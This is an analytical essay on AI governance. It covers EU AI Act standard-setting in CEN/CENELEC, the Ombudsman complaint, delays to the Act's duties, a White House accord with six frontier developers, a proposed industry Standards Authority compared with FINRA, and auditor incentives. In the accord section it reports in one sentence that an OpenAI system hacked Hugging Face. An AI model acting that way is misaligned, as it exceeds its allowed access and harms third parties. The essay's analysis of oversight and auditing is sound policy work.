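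The committee eventually agreed to go through the international text line by line, keeping what fitted the Act and changing the rest. The Commission separately ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for meeting the Act's quality management requirement. The companies therefore failed to get their preferred text adopted whole, but the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

This is decent evidence that companies tried to bring a more convenient definition into European law, and that other experts and the Commission could stop them. It rests partly on one anonymous source, but the Commission confirmed the conflict over the definition. Now that the European standard on quality management is in force, a researcher could compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 to see how much of the international wording survived.

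The same problem could arise in other standards. Corporate Europe Observatory found that more than a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 were highly similar to ISO/IEC texts. Seven of those international texts had a named editor, and six of the editors worked for companies. The EU-funded groups that represent consumers and workers in JTC 21 have no automatic right to attend the international meetings, so company experts already know some of the wording before those groups can comment on it.

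But a vague standard doesn't prove that companies weakened it. *Standardised bias?* (Davis and Schmidt, 2025) points out that experts disagree about what bias in AI is, and that the right test depends on where a system is used. A hospital might want a diagnostic tool to miss the same share of cancers in men and women, for example, while an employer might compare the share of men and women that its software shortlists. A single standard for both could easily be too vague to guide anyone or too rigid to suit most users.

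Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their texts general, and that the main standard on trustworthy AI may largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. She proposes writing standards for particular uses, where experts can set specific requirements. That would probably make each standard more demanding, but civil society groups that can barely keep up with one committee might then have to follow several.

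### The complaint to the Ombudsman

In January 2025, the Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that it was not responsible for the content CEN and CENELEC produced or how they produced it, and that it was "only empowered to review standards once they are drafted". In July, the group complained to the Ombudsman. It asked for public minutes and working documents, a list of the experts' affiliations, a rule that consultants disclose their clients, and better representation of the public interest.

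In its reply in February 2026, the Commission described a more active role. Seven of its officials were registered as observers in JTC 21, where they could explain the law but not vote or take part in the drafting. A year earlier, about a dozen officials had reviewed all the draft standards and found problems with their scope, level of detail and how they fitted together. But the Commission maintained that it couldn't interfere in the technical content of a standard that met the legal requirements.

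The Commission can reject a standard that falls short of the Act, as it did with ISO/IEC 42001. But the Act's wording is broad, and standards of very different strictness might satisfy it. A committee could choose the least demanding of these, and the Commission would have no clear ground to reject it.

The Commission conceded little on openness. It said it had no documents showing the experts' employers, because the committee's online platform lists only the national body that appointed each person. It also refused to apply the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. Those rules would exclude every company that sells AI systems, and the committee would lose expertise it needs.

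The objection is fair, but it does not apply to most of what the complainant wanted. Company engineers can disclose their employers, and consultants their clients, without leaving the committee.

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied at first. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of 30 April 2026, she wrote that important issues remained, especially public access to agendas, minutes and the list of members. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in seeing finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but it did not decide whether the same applies to documents produced during drafting.

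The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration, according to her *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). In her view, the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed standards meaningfully before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged it to use its influence to make the bodies more transparent, and made several suggestions.

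The outcome counts in the Commission's favour, but the Ombudsman judged only the Commission's conduct. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations outside her remit, so her finding doesn't settle whether companies have too much influence over the standards those two bodies write.

### How late standards postponed the law

The Commission wanted the AI standards by August 2025, a year before the duties for most high-risk systems were due to begin. When it became clear that JTC 21 would miss the deadline, companies complained that they would have to comply without knowing what compliance involved.

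In July 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act. It delayed the duties for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) lists the new dates.

There was a good case for delaying the duties until the standards were ready. The duties could legally have started without them, but each company would then have had to work out its own way of complying. Large companies have lawyers to do this, but a start-up with eight employees might have spent months on the wrong tests or left the market.

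The postponement also benefited companies that would rather not comply at all. If meeting the Act costs a company €100,000 a month, a 16-month delay saves it €1.6 million. A company can seek a delay without openly opposing the law by asking for another round of comments in a working group, and the request may even be reasonable.

Some of the people Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the work to keep standard-setting at the international level. They offered no documents to support this, and the delay may have innocent causes. The subject is difficult, many of the experts are new to standards, and the Commission sent its first request before lawmakers had agreed on the final text of the Act. The year lost over ISO/IEC 42001 is consistent with either explanation, since the companies that proposed it may have thought it would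 save time.

How a postponement is designed affects how strongly it rewards delay. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were ready, and no later than the dates in 2027 and 2028. Under that proposal, a committee that finished early would have brought forward its own members' duties. The adopted law has fixed dates, so slow drafting does not automatically delay the duties. But lawmakers have already postponed the duties once because the standards were late, and companies may expect another postponement.

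Delay can also make the process less open. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC announced exceptional measures to speed up the work. A small group of already active experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that won enough support in the enquiry vote could skip the final vote. The public could still comment, but without a final vote, critics who weren't satisfied with the response would have no further chance to persuade national bodies to vote against the text.

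### Paid places, open drafts and common specifications

The EU already pays four outside organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in setting European standards. Together they receive about €4.2 million a year for all their standards work, of which AI is a small part. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) receives €366,000 of this. The money has had some effect. The consumer group ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness.

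More money would help these groups attend meetings and propose wording, but they still couldn't vote. In the earlier example of a committee voting on hours of testing, outsiders raised the requirement because they could vote. Public-interest experts might therefore have more influence in the national mirror committees, which decide how each country votes. The Ada Lovelace Institute has proposed funding a wider range of groups and creating a central hub to support them. A hub could explain the procedures to new experts, who would otherwise spend nine months learning them.

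Publishing drafts is harder, because CEN and CENELEC earn money from selling standards, and few people would pay for a standard if they could read a nearly identical draft for free. The Court's ruling on finished standards already threatens that income, and ISO and IEC have gone to court in response. If drafts were free, someone else, probably the EU, might have to cover part of the cost of writing standards.

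None of this is a good reason to keep the membership secret. CEN and CENELEC don't sell lists of members' names, employers and clients, and the French, British and Dutch bodies already publish lists of who sits on their AI committees. Such a list would let outsiders notice when seven delegates work for the same company. Publishing it would probably cost less than any other change proposed for JTC 21, although it wouldn't by itself make a standard stricter.

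The Commission could attach such conditions to its requests or write them into law. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation on European standardisation to replace the one from 2012 (Adach, 2026, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*). The proposals also aim to make standard-setting faster, which could make wider participation harder, since newcomers need more time than experts who have done the job for twenty years.

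Karen Yeung, a law professor at Birmingham, and Patricia Shaw, a consultant, propose taking some standards away from the committee, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. CEN and CENELEC would continue to write standards that mainly help products work together or protect health and safety. Where a standard is politically contested, or the public's interests conflict with the companies', the Commission would lead the drafting of "common specifications" in a more open process. The AI Act already allows the Commission to adopt these if the standards bodies fail to deliver, and following them also gives a company a presumption of conformity.

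The main advantage of having the Commission write the requirements is public accountability. Unlike a working group, its officials have to answer to the European Parliament for choices about values, such as how much bias is acceptable. But the Commission would need many more technical staff, or it would depend on the same companies for advice. Developers could also get privileged access, as they did with the code of practice, although public drafts would let outsiders see which requirements had changed.

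Companies could lobby over which of the two tracks a standard goes into. They would have a reason to describe a question about discrimination as a technical one, and Yeung and Shaw acknowledge that someone still has to work out the criteria for sorting standards.

Common specifications could also discourage delay. If the Commission announced that its own text would apply wherever a standard was still missing by a set date, companies that preferred the committee's version would have a reason to finish it. In February 2026, the Commission said it was not planning to write common specifications but might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It would reconsider if it found the finished standards inadequate.

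## American developers' plans to regulate themselves

Several leading developers in the United States spent the second half of 2026 planning safety rules that they would largely write themselves. In Europe, developers have to persuade outsiders to accept the wording they want. Independent experts drafted the code of practice, and the Commission can reject what JTC 21 writes.

American developers are pursuing two linked efforts to regulate themselves. One is an accord with the White House that lets the companies' own industry association define important terms. The other is a private body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, modelled on the self-regulator for American stockbrokers.

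### The accord of 29 September

The accord came after an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, credits the hack with starting the latest push for safety. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI development to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). President Trump dismissed warnings about AI's risks as "hoaxes".

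On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, and Musk for xAI, which belongs to SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the companies it lists.

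Each company promised to do four things:

1. Run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and stop models from hacking other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
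3. Have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing this work and receiving the auditors' reports.

The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some on 3 December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that the government calls the task force the Super Intelligence Force because Trump had signed an order on the day of the accord to replace the term "artificial intelligence". The table lists the dates Stan reports beside what the companies were already doing.

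| Promise | Dates agreed on 3 December | Was it new? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Mostly not, since all six had published safety frameworks by the end of 2025 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December | Not for OpenAI or Anthropic |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Partly, since outsiders already tested some models but seldom audited a company's controls |
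| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting by 31 January 2027 | Not for OpenAI, whose board gave a safety committee this kind of role in 2024 |

Some of the companies had promised outside testing before. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three others committed to internal and external red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses. Nvidia joined them two months later. The 2026 promise also requires the auditor to examine the company's controls, because testing the model alone doesn't show whether anyone would notice a failure.

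But the auditor assesses whether controls work "as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer designs a filter to block 60% of requests for help with dangerous biology, and an auditor finds that it blocks 61%. The filter works as intended, although it lets through almost two in five dangerous requests. The minimum standards due in January won't necessarily solve this problem, because each company sets its own.

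The auditor's reports also go to the company's board committee, whereas the Illinois law will require developers to publish a redacted version. A board committee can restrain managers, but less so where one person controls the board. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he could replace any director who took an auditor's warning more seriously than he wanted.

Meta refused to sign the European code of practice, citing legal uncertainty, but it signed an accord that leaves almost every important term undefined. One likely reason is that vague terms are a risk to a company only when a regulator can fine it.

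### What happens to a company that breaks its promise

The accord contains no penalties. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" he had already seen among developers. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and wouldn't be the only thing the companies ever did. Basu (2026) gave a less favorable summary of the terms, "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves," in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

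The December dates are not firm either. The White House described them as commitments that the companies "will aim" to meet, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

Existing law might still give the promises some force. When companies made their voluntary pledges in 2023, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and that breaking a public promise may count as one. The same reasoning applies in 2026. Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026) reports that when Trump announced the task force on 4 October, he named the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to help lead it alongside the intelligence director.

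An FTC case would be hard to win, though, because the agency would have to show that a company misled people. A company that promised to "aim" for a meeting by January has not obviously deceived anyone if the meeting takes place in March. A company that hired a friendly consultant for a week could say it had hired an external auditor. When Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

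The administration's informal power is probably a stronger incentive. The administration had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models. In October the task force started work and told developers to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If a developer ignored the accord, the administration might therefore delay its next launch. But this pressure depends on what officials want at the time, so they could excuse a company they liked or punish one that had kept all its promises.

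The accord doesn't ask anyone to slow down, an issue Amodei had raised two weeks earlier. It came from a president who opposes federal AI legislation, so it may serve partly as a substitute for law, though it leaves room for Congress to write its terms into a statute.

### The Frontier Model Forum defines the terms

The accord requires an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define independence or specify what the work should include. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment through assessments of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would gain from a rule limiting them to qualified firms, but the accord's wording clearly leaves the gap she describes.

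The Frontier Model Forum will have a large role in these plans. On 4 December, a day after the meeting with the task force, the Forum announced a committee that will define terms such as "audit" and "safety case" and draft guidance on outside assessment. According to Faisal, the task force will also communicate with the six companies through the Forum. Two of those companies, Nvidia and SpaceX, were not among the six members that the Forum had announced by 2024, so unless they have joined since, it will be speaking for companies that don't belong to it.

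These terms need definitions, and the companies know which kinds of access are technically possible. Shared definitions would also let outsiders compare one company's audit with another's. However, the Forum announced its committee only 27 days before the deadline for hiring auditors, so some companies may sign contracts before the committee has agreed on a definition of an audit.

The best guide to where the committee may start is a report on third-party assessments that the Frontier Model Forum published in August 2025. It describes three things outsiders can do:

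- They can confirm a developer's own work by rerunning some of its tests, reviewing its methods, or examining how it got from the results to the conclusion that a model is safe.
- They can test the model with methods of their own choosing, including attempts to get past its safeguards.
- They can supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, for example by designing a test of knowledge about dangerous pathogens.

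Outsiders have the most independence when they choose their own methods, and the least when they supplement the developer's staff. An outside biologist who helps a company write its tests does useful work, but is closer to a contractor than an auditor. If the committee called all three kinds of work an audit, a company could meet its promise to the White House by paying for help it wanted anyway.

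The 2025 report is cautious about how much outsiders should do. It recommends assessments "where appropriate", lets developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep the assessments should go, and advises giving outsiders "only the minimum information necessary". It even allows a company's own employees to take part in an open-ended assessment, if they are independent enough of the teams whose work they are checking.

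Elsewhere in the report, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that reviewing documents shows how a company designed its safeguards rather than how they work under stress. It also concedes that training a model to refuse dangerous requests often changes it only superficially, and that tests are hard to compare because technical standards don't exist. The report omits auditing, and the Forum planned a later publication to relate the report's terms to those that other industries use.

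The new committee therefore has to go further than the 2025 report did, and other people have already proposed stricter definitions. The *Frontier AI Auditing* paper proposes that audits cover risks across the whole company, including those from models it uses only internally. An open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), appeared eleven days before the accord with more than 100 signatories. The signatories ask developers to let several outside organisations work inside the company and give them full editorial control over what they publish. They also say these organisations should not be owned or governed by a developer, do other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

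The letter and the 2025 report would produce very different audits, and the accord's wording would fit either. If a developer used a new model internally for four months before releasing it, the letter's conditions would let outsiders examine the company's practices during those months and publish their conclusions, including any disagreement with its staff. Under the 2025 report, the developer could instead bring in one assessor shortly before the release and supply a set of documents and test results.

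The other term on the committee's list, "safety case", means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from operators of offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator has to submit its case to a regulator and can't run the installation until the regulator accepts it. The Forum's committee could define a safety case in the same terms but leave out the regulator, in which case each company would judge its own argument.

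The committee's definitions could also matter outside the accord, especially once Illinois starts to require annual audits. A developer accused of hiring a weak auditor could point out that the audit met the industry's definition. A court wouldn't have to accept this, but it might find the definition persuasive if nobody had published a better one.

### From Hassabis's essay to a private authority

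The Standards Authority for Frontier AI began as a proposal for a more official organisation. In July 2026, The Straits Times reports, Hassabis proposed an American body to test the leading models before companies release them. He wrote that its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", because it would need excellent technical staff and a great deal of computing power.

OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on this idea, with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as its model, according to The Straits Times. These are the best-established public facts about the plan.

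Most of the other details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. On 24 September it reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan, summarising the story, adds that the authority's name is tentative and that the working group has considered several well-known people for chief executive. Later reports said the authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. None of them described how it would enforce its rules.

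According to the same account, the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. If this is right, the companies did not set out to escape oversight, and it would be unfair to treat the lack of it as proof of capture. But they chose to go ahead without oversight when they could have waited or asked Congress to act.

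OpenAI continued to ask publicly for a government role. Altman called for national and international standards in a speech to the UN Security Council on 23 September, a day after 21 countries and the EU had called for international oversight of frontier AI. OpenAI has also asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. The three companies do not appear to have launched their authority by early December.

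### How the plan differs from FINRA

FINRA took its present form in 2007, but its main predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), dates from the 1930s. In 1938, Congress allowed brokers to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets. Almost every feature that gives FINRA its power comes from that arrangement with the government.

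| | FINRA | The Standards Authority, as confirmed or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | The law requires nearly every broker that serves the public to join | Three founders, with no law requiring anyone to join |
| Approval of rules | The SEC approves most new rules and can change old ones | No government oversight |
| Board | Members from outside the industry outnumber those from inside | Unknown |
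| Funding | Compulsory fees from more than 3,000 firms | Mostly from industry, in Hassabis's proposal |
| Discipline | Fines, suspensions and expulsion | Unknown |
| Appeals | An internal council, then the SEC, then a federal court | Unknown |

The most important difference is that brokers have to belong to FINRA, while a developer that dislikes a rule of the Standards Authority could resign and still release its model. A broker can't leave FINRA without giving up most of its business.

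The five developers in the earlier example do 0, 100, 200, 400 and 800 hours of outside testing. If the three that test most formed a voluntary body and set its standard by majority vote, they would require 400 hours. This would be an improvement, because one member would have to double its testing. But the two developers that test least would stay outside, and the member that had to do more could leave whenever a rival got ahead. Customers, insurers or the government could discourage members from leaving by buying only from members or insuring only them.

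The SEC's oversight of FINRA's rules protects the public. Before a rule takes effect, the SEC normally publishes it for comment and checks that it is consistent with the securities laws. It can also impose a rule that FINRA's members don't want. The Standards Authority would have no such agency overseeing it, so it could hold public consultations but would be free to ignore them.

Government approval can also protect the members. Antitrust law forbids rivals to restrict competition, so competitors that agree to delay a product risk a lawsuit. In a 1975 case about stockbrokers' commissions, the Supreme Court held that SEC supervision protected the New York Stock Exchange from an antitrust claim. AI developers would have no equivalent protection. Their lawyers might therefore steer the Standards Authority away from the strictest rules, such as a joint limit on how fast members train larger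 models, and towards legally safer subjects, such as how to report a test.

The Stock Exchange case also lends some support to Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, who accuses the biggest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. For more than a century, the exchange's members used their right to regulate themselves to fix the commissions that customers paid, until the SEC abolished the practice in 1975. Gomez runs a smaller competitor, so he has a reason to be suspicious, but an authority that certifies auditors and sets conditions for release would have some power to keep such competitors out.

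Industry pays for both FINRA and the Standards Authority, but the two differ in how much they depend on any one company. The average firm supplies about 0.03% of the fees that FINRA's members pay, though the largest firms pay far more. If three developers shared the Standards Authority's costs equally, each would supply a third. A threat by one of them to stop paying, even an unspoken one, could force the authority to dismiss staff.

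FINRA can demand documents and testimony from its members, and it can ban a person from the industry for refusing. In 2021 it ordered Robinhood, a share-trading app, to pay about $70 million for misleading customers and for other failures, its largest penalty at the time. A developer might not join a body that could do these things, which may be why reports about the Standards Authority don't describe its powers.

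A company that thinks FINRA has treated it unfairly can appeal from a hearing panel to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. In November 2024, one of those courts ruled that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because a private body can't use that much government power unsupervised. Congress would face the same problem if it later made membership of the Standards Authority compulsory. It would have to give a federal agency the last word, which the current plan does not do.

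### How well FINRA has worked

Even a complete copy of FINRA would still have weaknesses, as its history shows. In the early 1990s, FINRA's predecessor, NASD, both owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. The economists William Christie and Paul Schultz examined dealers' quotes for 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks. Prices moved in eighths of a dollar at the time, but for 70 of the stocks, dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths. This kept the gap between the buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, when it could have been half as wide, and investors paid the difference.

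In 1996, after an investigation, the SEC concluded that NASD had not policed its dealers properly and that the dealers had too much influence over it. NASD agreed to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years and to give at least half of its board seats to people from outside the industry. FINRA's outside majority, one of its better features, came out of that scandal and a government order.

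Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because Nasdaq's quotes were public. Nobody outside a developer has comparable data on how it tests unreleased models, so a lax authority for frontier AI might go unnoticed for longer.

FINRA also missed two of the largest frauds in American history. It examined firms run by Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, and Allen Stanford while both men were taking billions of dollars from investors. A review committee appointed by FINRA reported in 2009 that the organisation had received credible warnings about Stanford years before his fraud collapsed. Its examiners had less chance of catching Madoff, because his fraud was in an advisory business outside FINRA's authority, but the committee found that they had missed opportunities there too.

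FINRA's record on ordinary misconduct is also mixed. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used FINRA's public records on American financial advisers and found that about 7% had a record of misconduct, and around a third of those were repeat offenders. About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found work in the industry again within a year. FINRA deserves credit for publishing the data, but the results suggest that it lets many risky advisers keep working.

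The strongest evidence in FINRA's favour is the share of firms that get examined. In 2011, the SEC examined about 8% of the investment advisers it supervised directly, while it and FINRA together examined more than half of all brokers. Congress had not given the SEC enough money to do the same for advisers, whereas FINRA could charge its members. An examination can be superficial, as the Madoff case shows, but a firm that expects one every couple of years has more reason to keep proper records than a firm that expects one every twelve.

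### A closer precedent without a supervisor

The American chemical industry may be a better comparison than FINRA for a body that no government agency oversees. In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental principles that its members had to adopt. In its first decade, the programme had no outside audits and no real penalties.

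*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the pollution records of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme. It found that members were improving more slowly than other chemical companies, and that companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to join. King and Lenox suggest that companies with poor records could use the programme to share the reputation of better ones, since nobody would expose or expel them.

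The comparison is imperfect because emissions from a chemical plant are easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. Responsible Care also had well over a hundred members, so a laggard could go unnoticed more easily than one of three famous companies could. The accord includes outside auditors from the start, which the chemical programme did not. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that shared principles alone will change what companies do.

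### The arguments over self-regulation

Supporters can argue that self-regulation is faster than legislation or formal standard-setting. The companies are due to have hired auditors by 31 December, three months after they signed the accord. The first audits under the Illinois act won't be due until 2028, and the first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act took almost three and a half years. A private body could also change a test within weeks if a new model made it useless. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono 2026), Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation, while acknowledging that it leaves questions open.

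The companies moved quickly largely because they put off the difficult decisions. They agreed in September to have an auditor, but by December they had not yet defined an audit. They have only just begun the hard bargaining that took the European committee years, and they could also let it drag on.

The argument from expertise is better. Testing a frontier model takes people who could earn very large salaries at a developer, and computing power that few governments have set aside for it. Hassabis is probably right that industry would have to pay for most of it. But industry can pay for testing without setting the rules. A government could charge developers a fee and appoint the testers itself, much as drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves their products.

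A shared minimum standard could also help careful companies that fear losing to rivals, and auditors with access to unreleased models could assure each developer that the others were meeting it. This is the most attractive feature of the Standards Authority, but it depends on details that the founders have not made public. Auditors could offer little reassurance if they saw only finished models, or if only the company that hired them saw their findings.

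Critics object to the principle of self-regulation as well as the details. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised the idea, as Stan reports. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only strong legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. Liability would help with accidents that a company can afford to pay for, but less with a catastrophe, because a bankrupt developer couldn't compensate the victims.

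Gomez objected that "the dispute is over who writes" the rules and who gets to participate. The three founders could easily address part of this objection by giving outsiders a majority on the Standards Authority's board before a scandal forces them to, and by admitting smaller developers on equal terms. Neither step would need the stalled executive order. It would be harder to bind a member that wanted to leave, since only a law could do that.

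## Auditors and certifiers paid by the companies they check

The six developers that promised the White House they would hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 will each choose and pay their own. Companies have long done this in accounting, pollution control and food safety. The arrangement gives auditors an income and access to the company, but also a reason to be lenient.

### What honesty can cost an auditor

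An invented example shows how strong that reason can be. An auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects five more years of work, and then finds a serious failing. Reporting the failing would halve the chance that the developer keeps the auditor on, which would cost the auditor $2.5 million on average. If outsiders discover one false pass in ten, the auditor would gain by hiding the failing unless the penalty for a false pass exceeded $25 million, because a one-in-ten chance of losing $25 million also costs $2.5 million on average.

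The example exaggerates the temptation because it treats the whole fee as profit and assumes the auditor cares only about money. The penalty can also include lost business. An auditor that worked for all six developers on these terms would expect $30 million over five years, and the fear of losing it all would be just enough to keep it honest. An auditor with one client would have only $5 million of future work to lose.

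Fines can only be raised so far, because a firm with a few dozen staff couldn't pay $25 million. Catching more false passes would help more. If outsiders discovered half of them, a penalty of just over $5 million would be enough to deter them. If someone other than the developer chose the auditor, the auditor might lose almost nothing by being honest.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that such changes work comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that the researchers ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator.

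Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from an auditor that the plant hires and pays. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

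The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
- They paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee of 45,000 rupees covered the measurements and left a modest profit.
- They sent engineering colleges to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
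- In the second year, they paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Re-checks found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

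The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors signing up.

Average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because of cleaner waste water. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The regulator usually reserved closure notices and power cuts for plants far above the limit, so a plant slightly above it had little to fear from an honest audit.

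Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. The researchers also warn that the results could fade over time if, for example, the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors. Still, this is much better evidence than anyone has about AI auditors, because the researchers assigned the plants at random and measured the true pollution separately.

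### What would work with six clients

A central pool would be the easiest part to copy. The six developers could each pay $1 million a year into a fund that hires the auditors. But whoever ran the fund would become the auditors' real client. If the Frontier Model Forum ran it, auditors would still depend on developers as a group, though not on any single developer.

Random assignment would be harder, because few people can do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. If three firms were qualified and one had a conflict of interest, the draw would be between only two. But random selection matters less than taking the choice of auditor away from the developer. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for complicated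 businesses that an auditor needs time to understand. A three-year term during which the developer couldn't dismiss the auditor would achieve much of what the Gujarat system did.

They also point out that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, although American experience suggests that reputation isn't enough without regulation. A small market can also discourage honest reporting, since all six developers would soon hear which auditor was difficult. If one adverse finding made each of the other five developers a tenth less likely to keep the auditor in the earlier example, honesty would cost that auditor another $2.5 million.

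With six companies, re-checking a fifth of the audits would cover about one company a year, so it would be better to repeat a sample of the tests from every audit. The re-checkers would need the same confidential access as the first team, and developers would probably resist giving it to them.

Paying auditors for accuracy would transfer least well to AI. Laboratories that measure emissions from the same chimney should get similar numbers, but experts can reasonably disagree about whether a developer is ready for a more dangerous model. A bonus for agreeing with the re-checker would encourage auditors to give the conventional answer. Such a bonus could still work for narrow measurements, such as the share of dangerous requests that a filter blocks.

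Gujarat also had a regulator that could close a plant, whereas under the White House accord the auditor reports to a committee of the developer's own board, which doesn't have to act on the report.

### How payment shapes what an auditor checks

An auditor can please a client without lying by agreeing to examine areas where it will probably find no problems. An audit could accurately conclude that a developer's public chatbot is well protected but miss a more capable model that only employees use. Its conclusion could also become wrong within days if the developer gave the chatbot a new tool. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls such mistakes "abstraction errors", in which someone treats one part of a company as if it represented the whole.

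A client that negotiates the contract can influence which model the auditor sees, how long the work lasts and what the auditor may publish. It can also offer the auditor consulting work. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its auditor Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Andersen risked losing both the audit and the consulting work if it upset Enron, and it checked work that it had helped to design. An AI auditor that advises a developer on its safety framework and then audits that framework would have the same problem.

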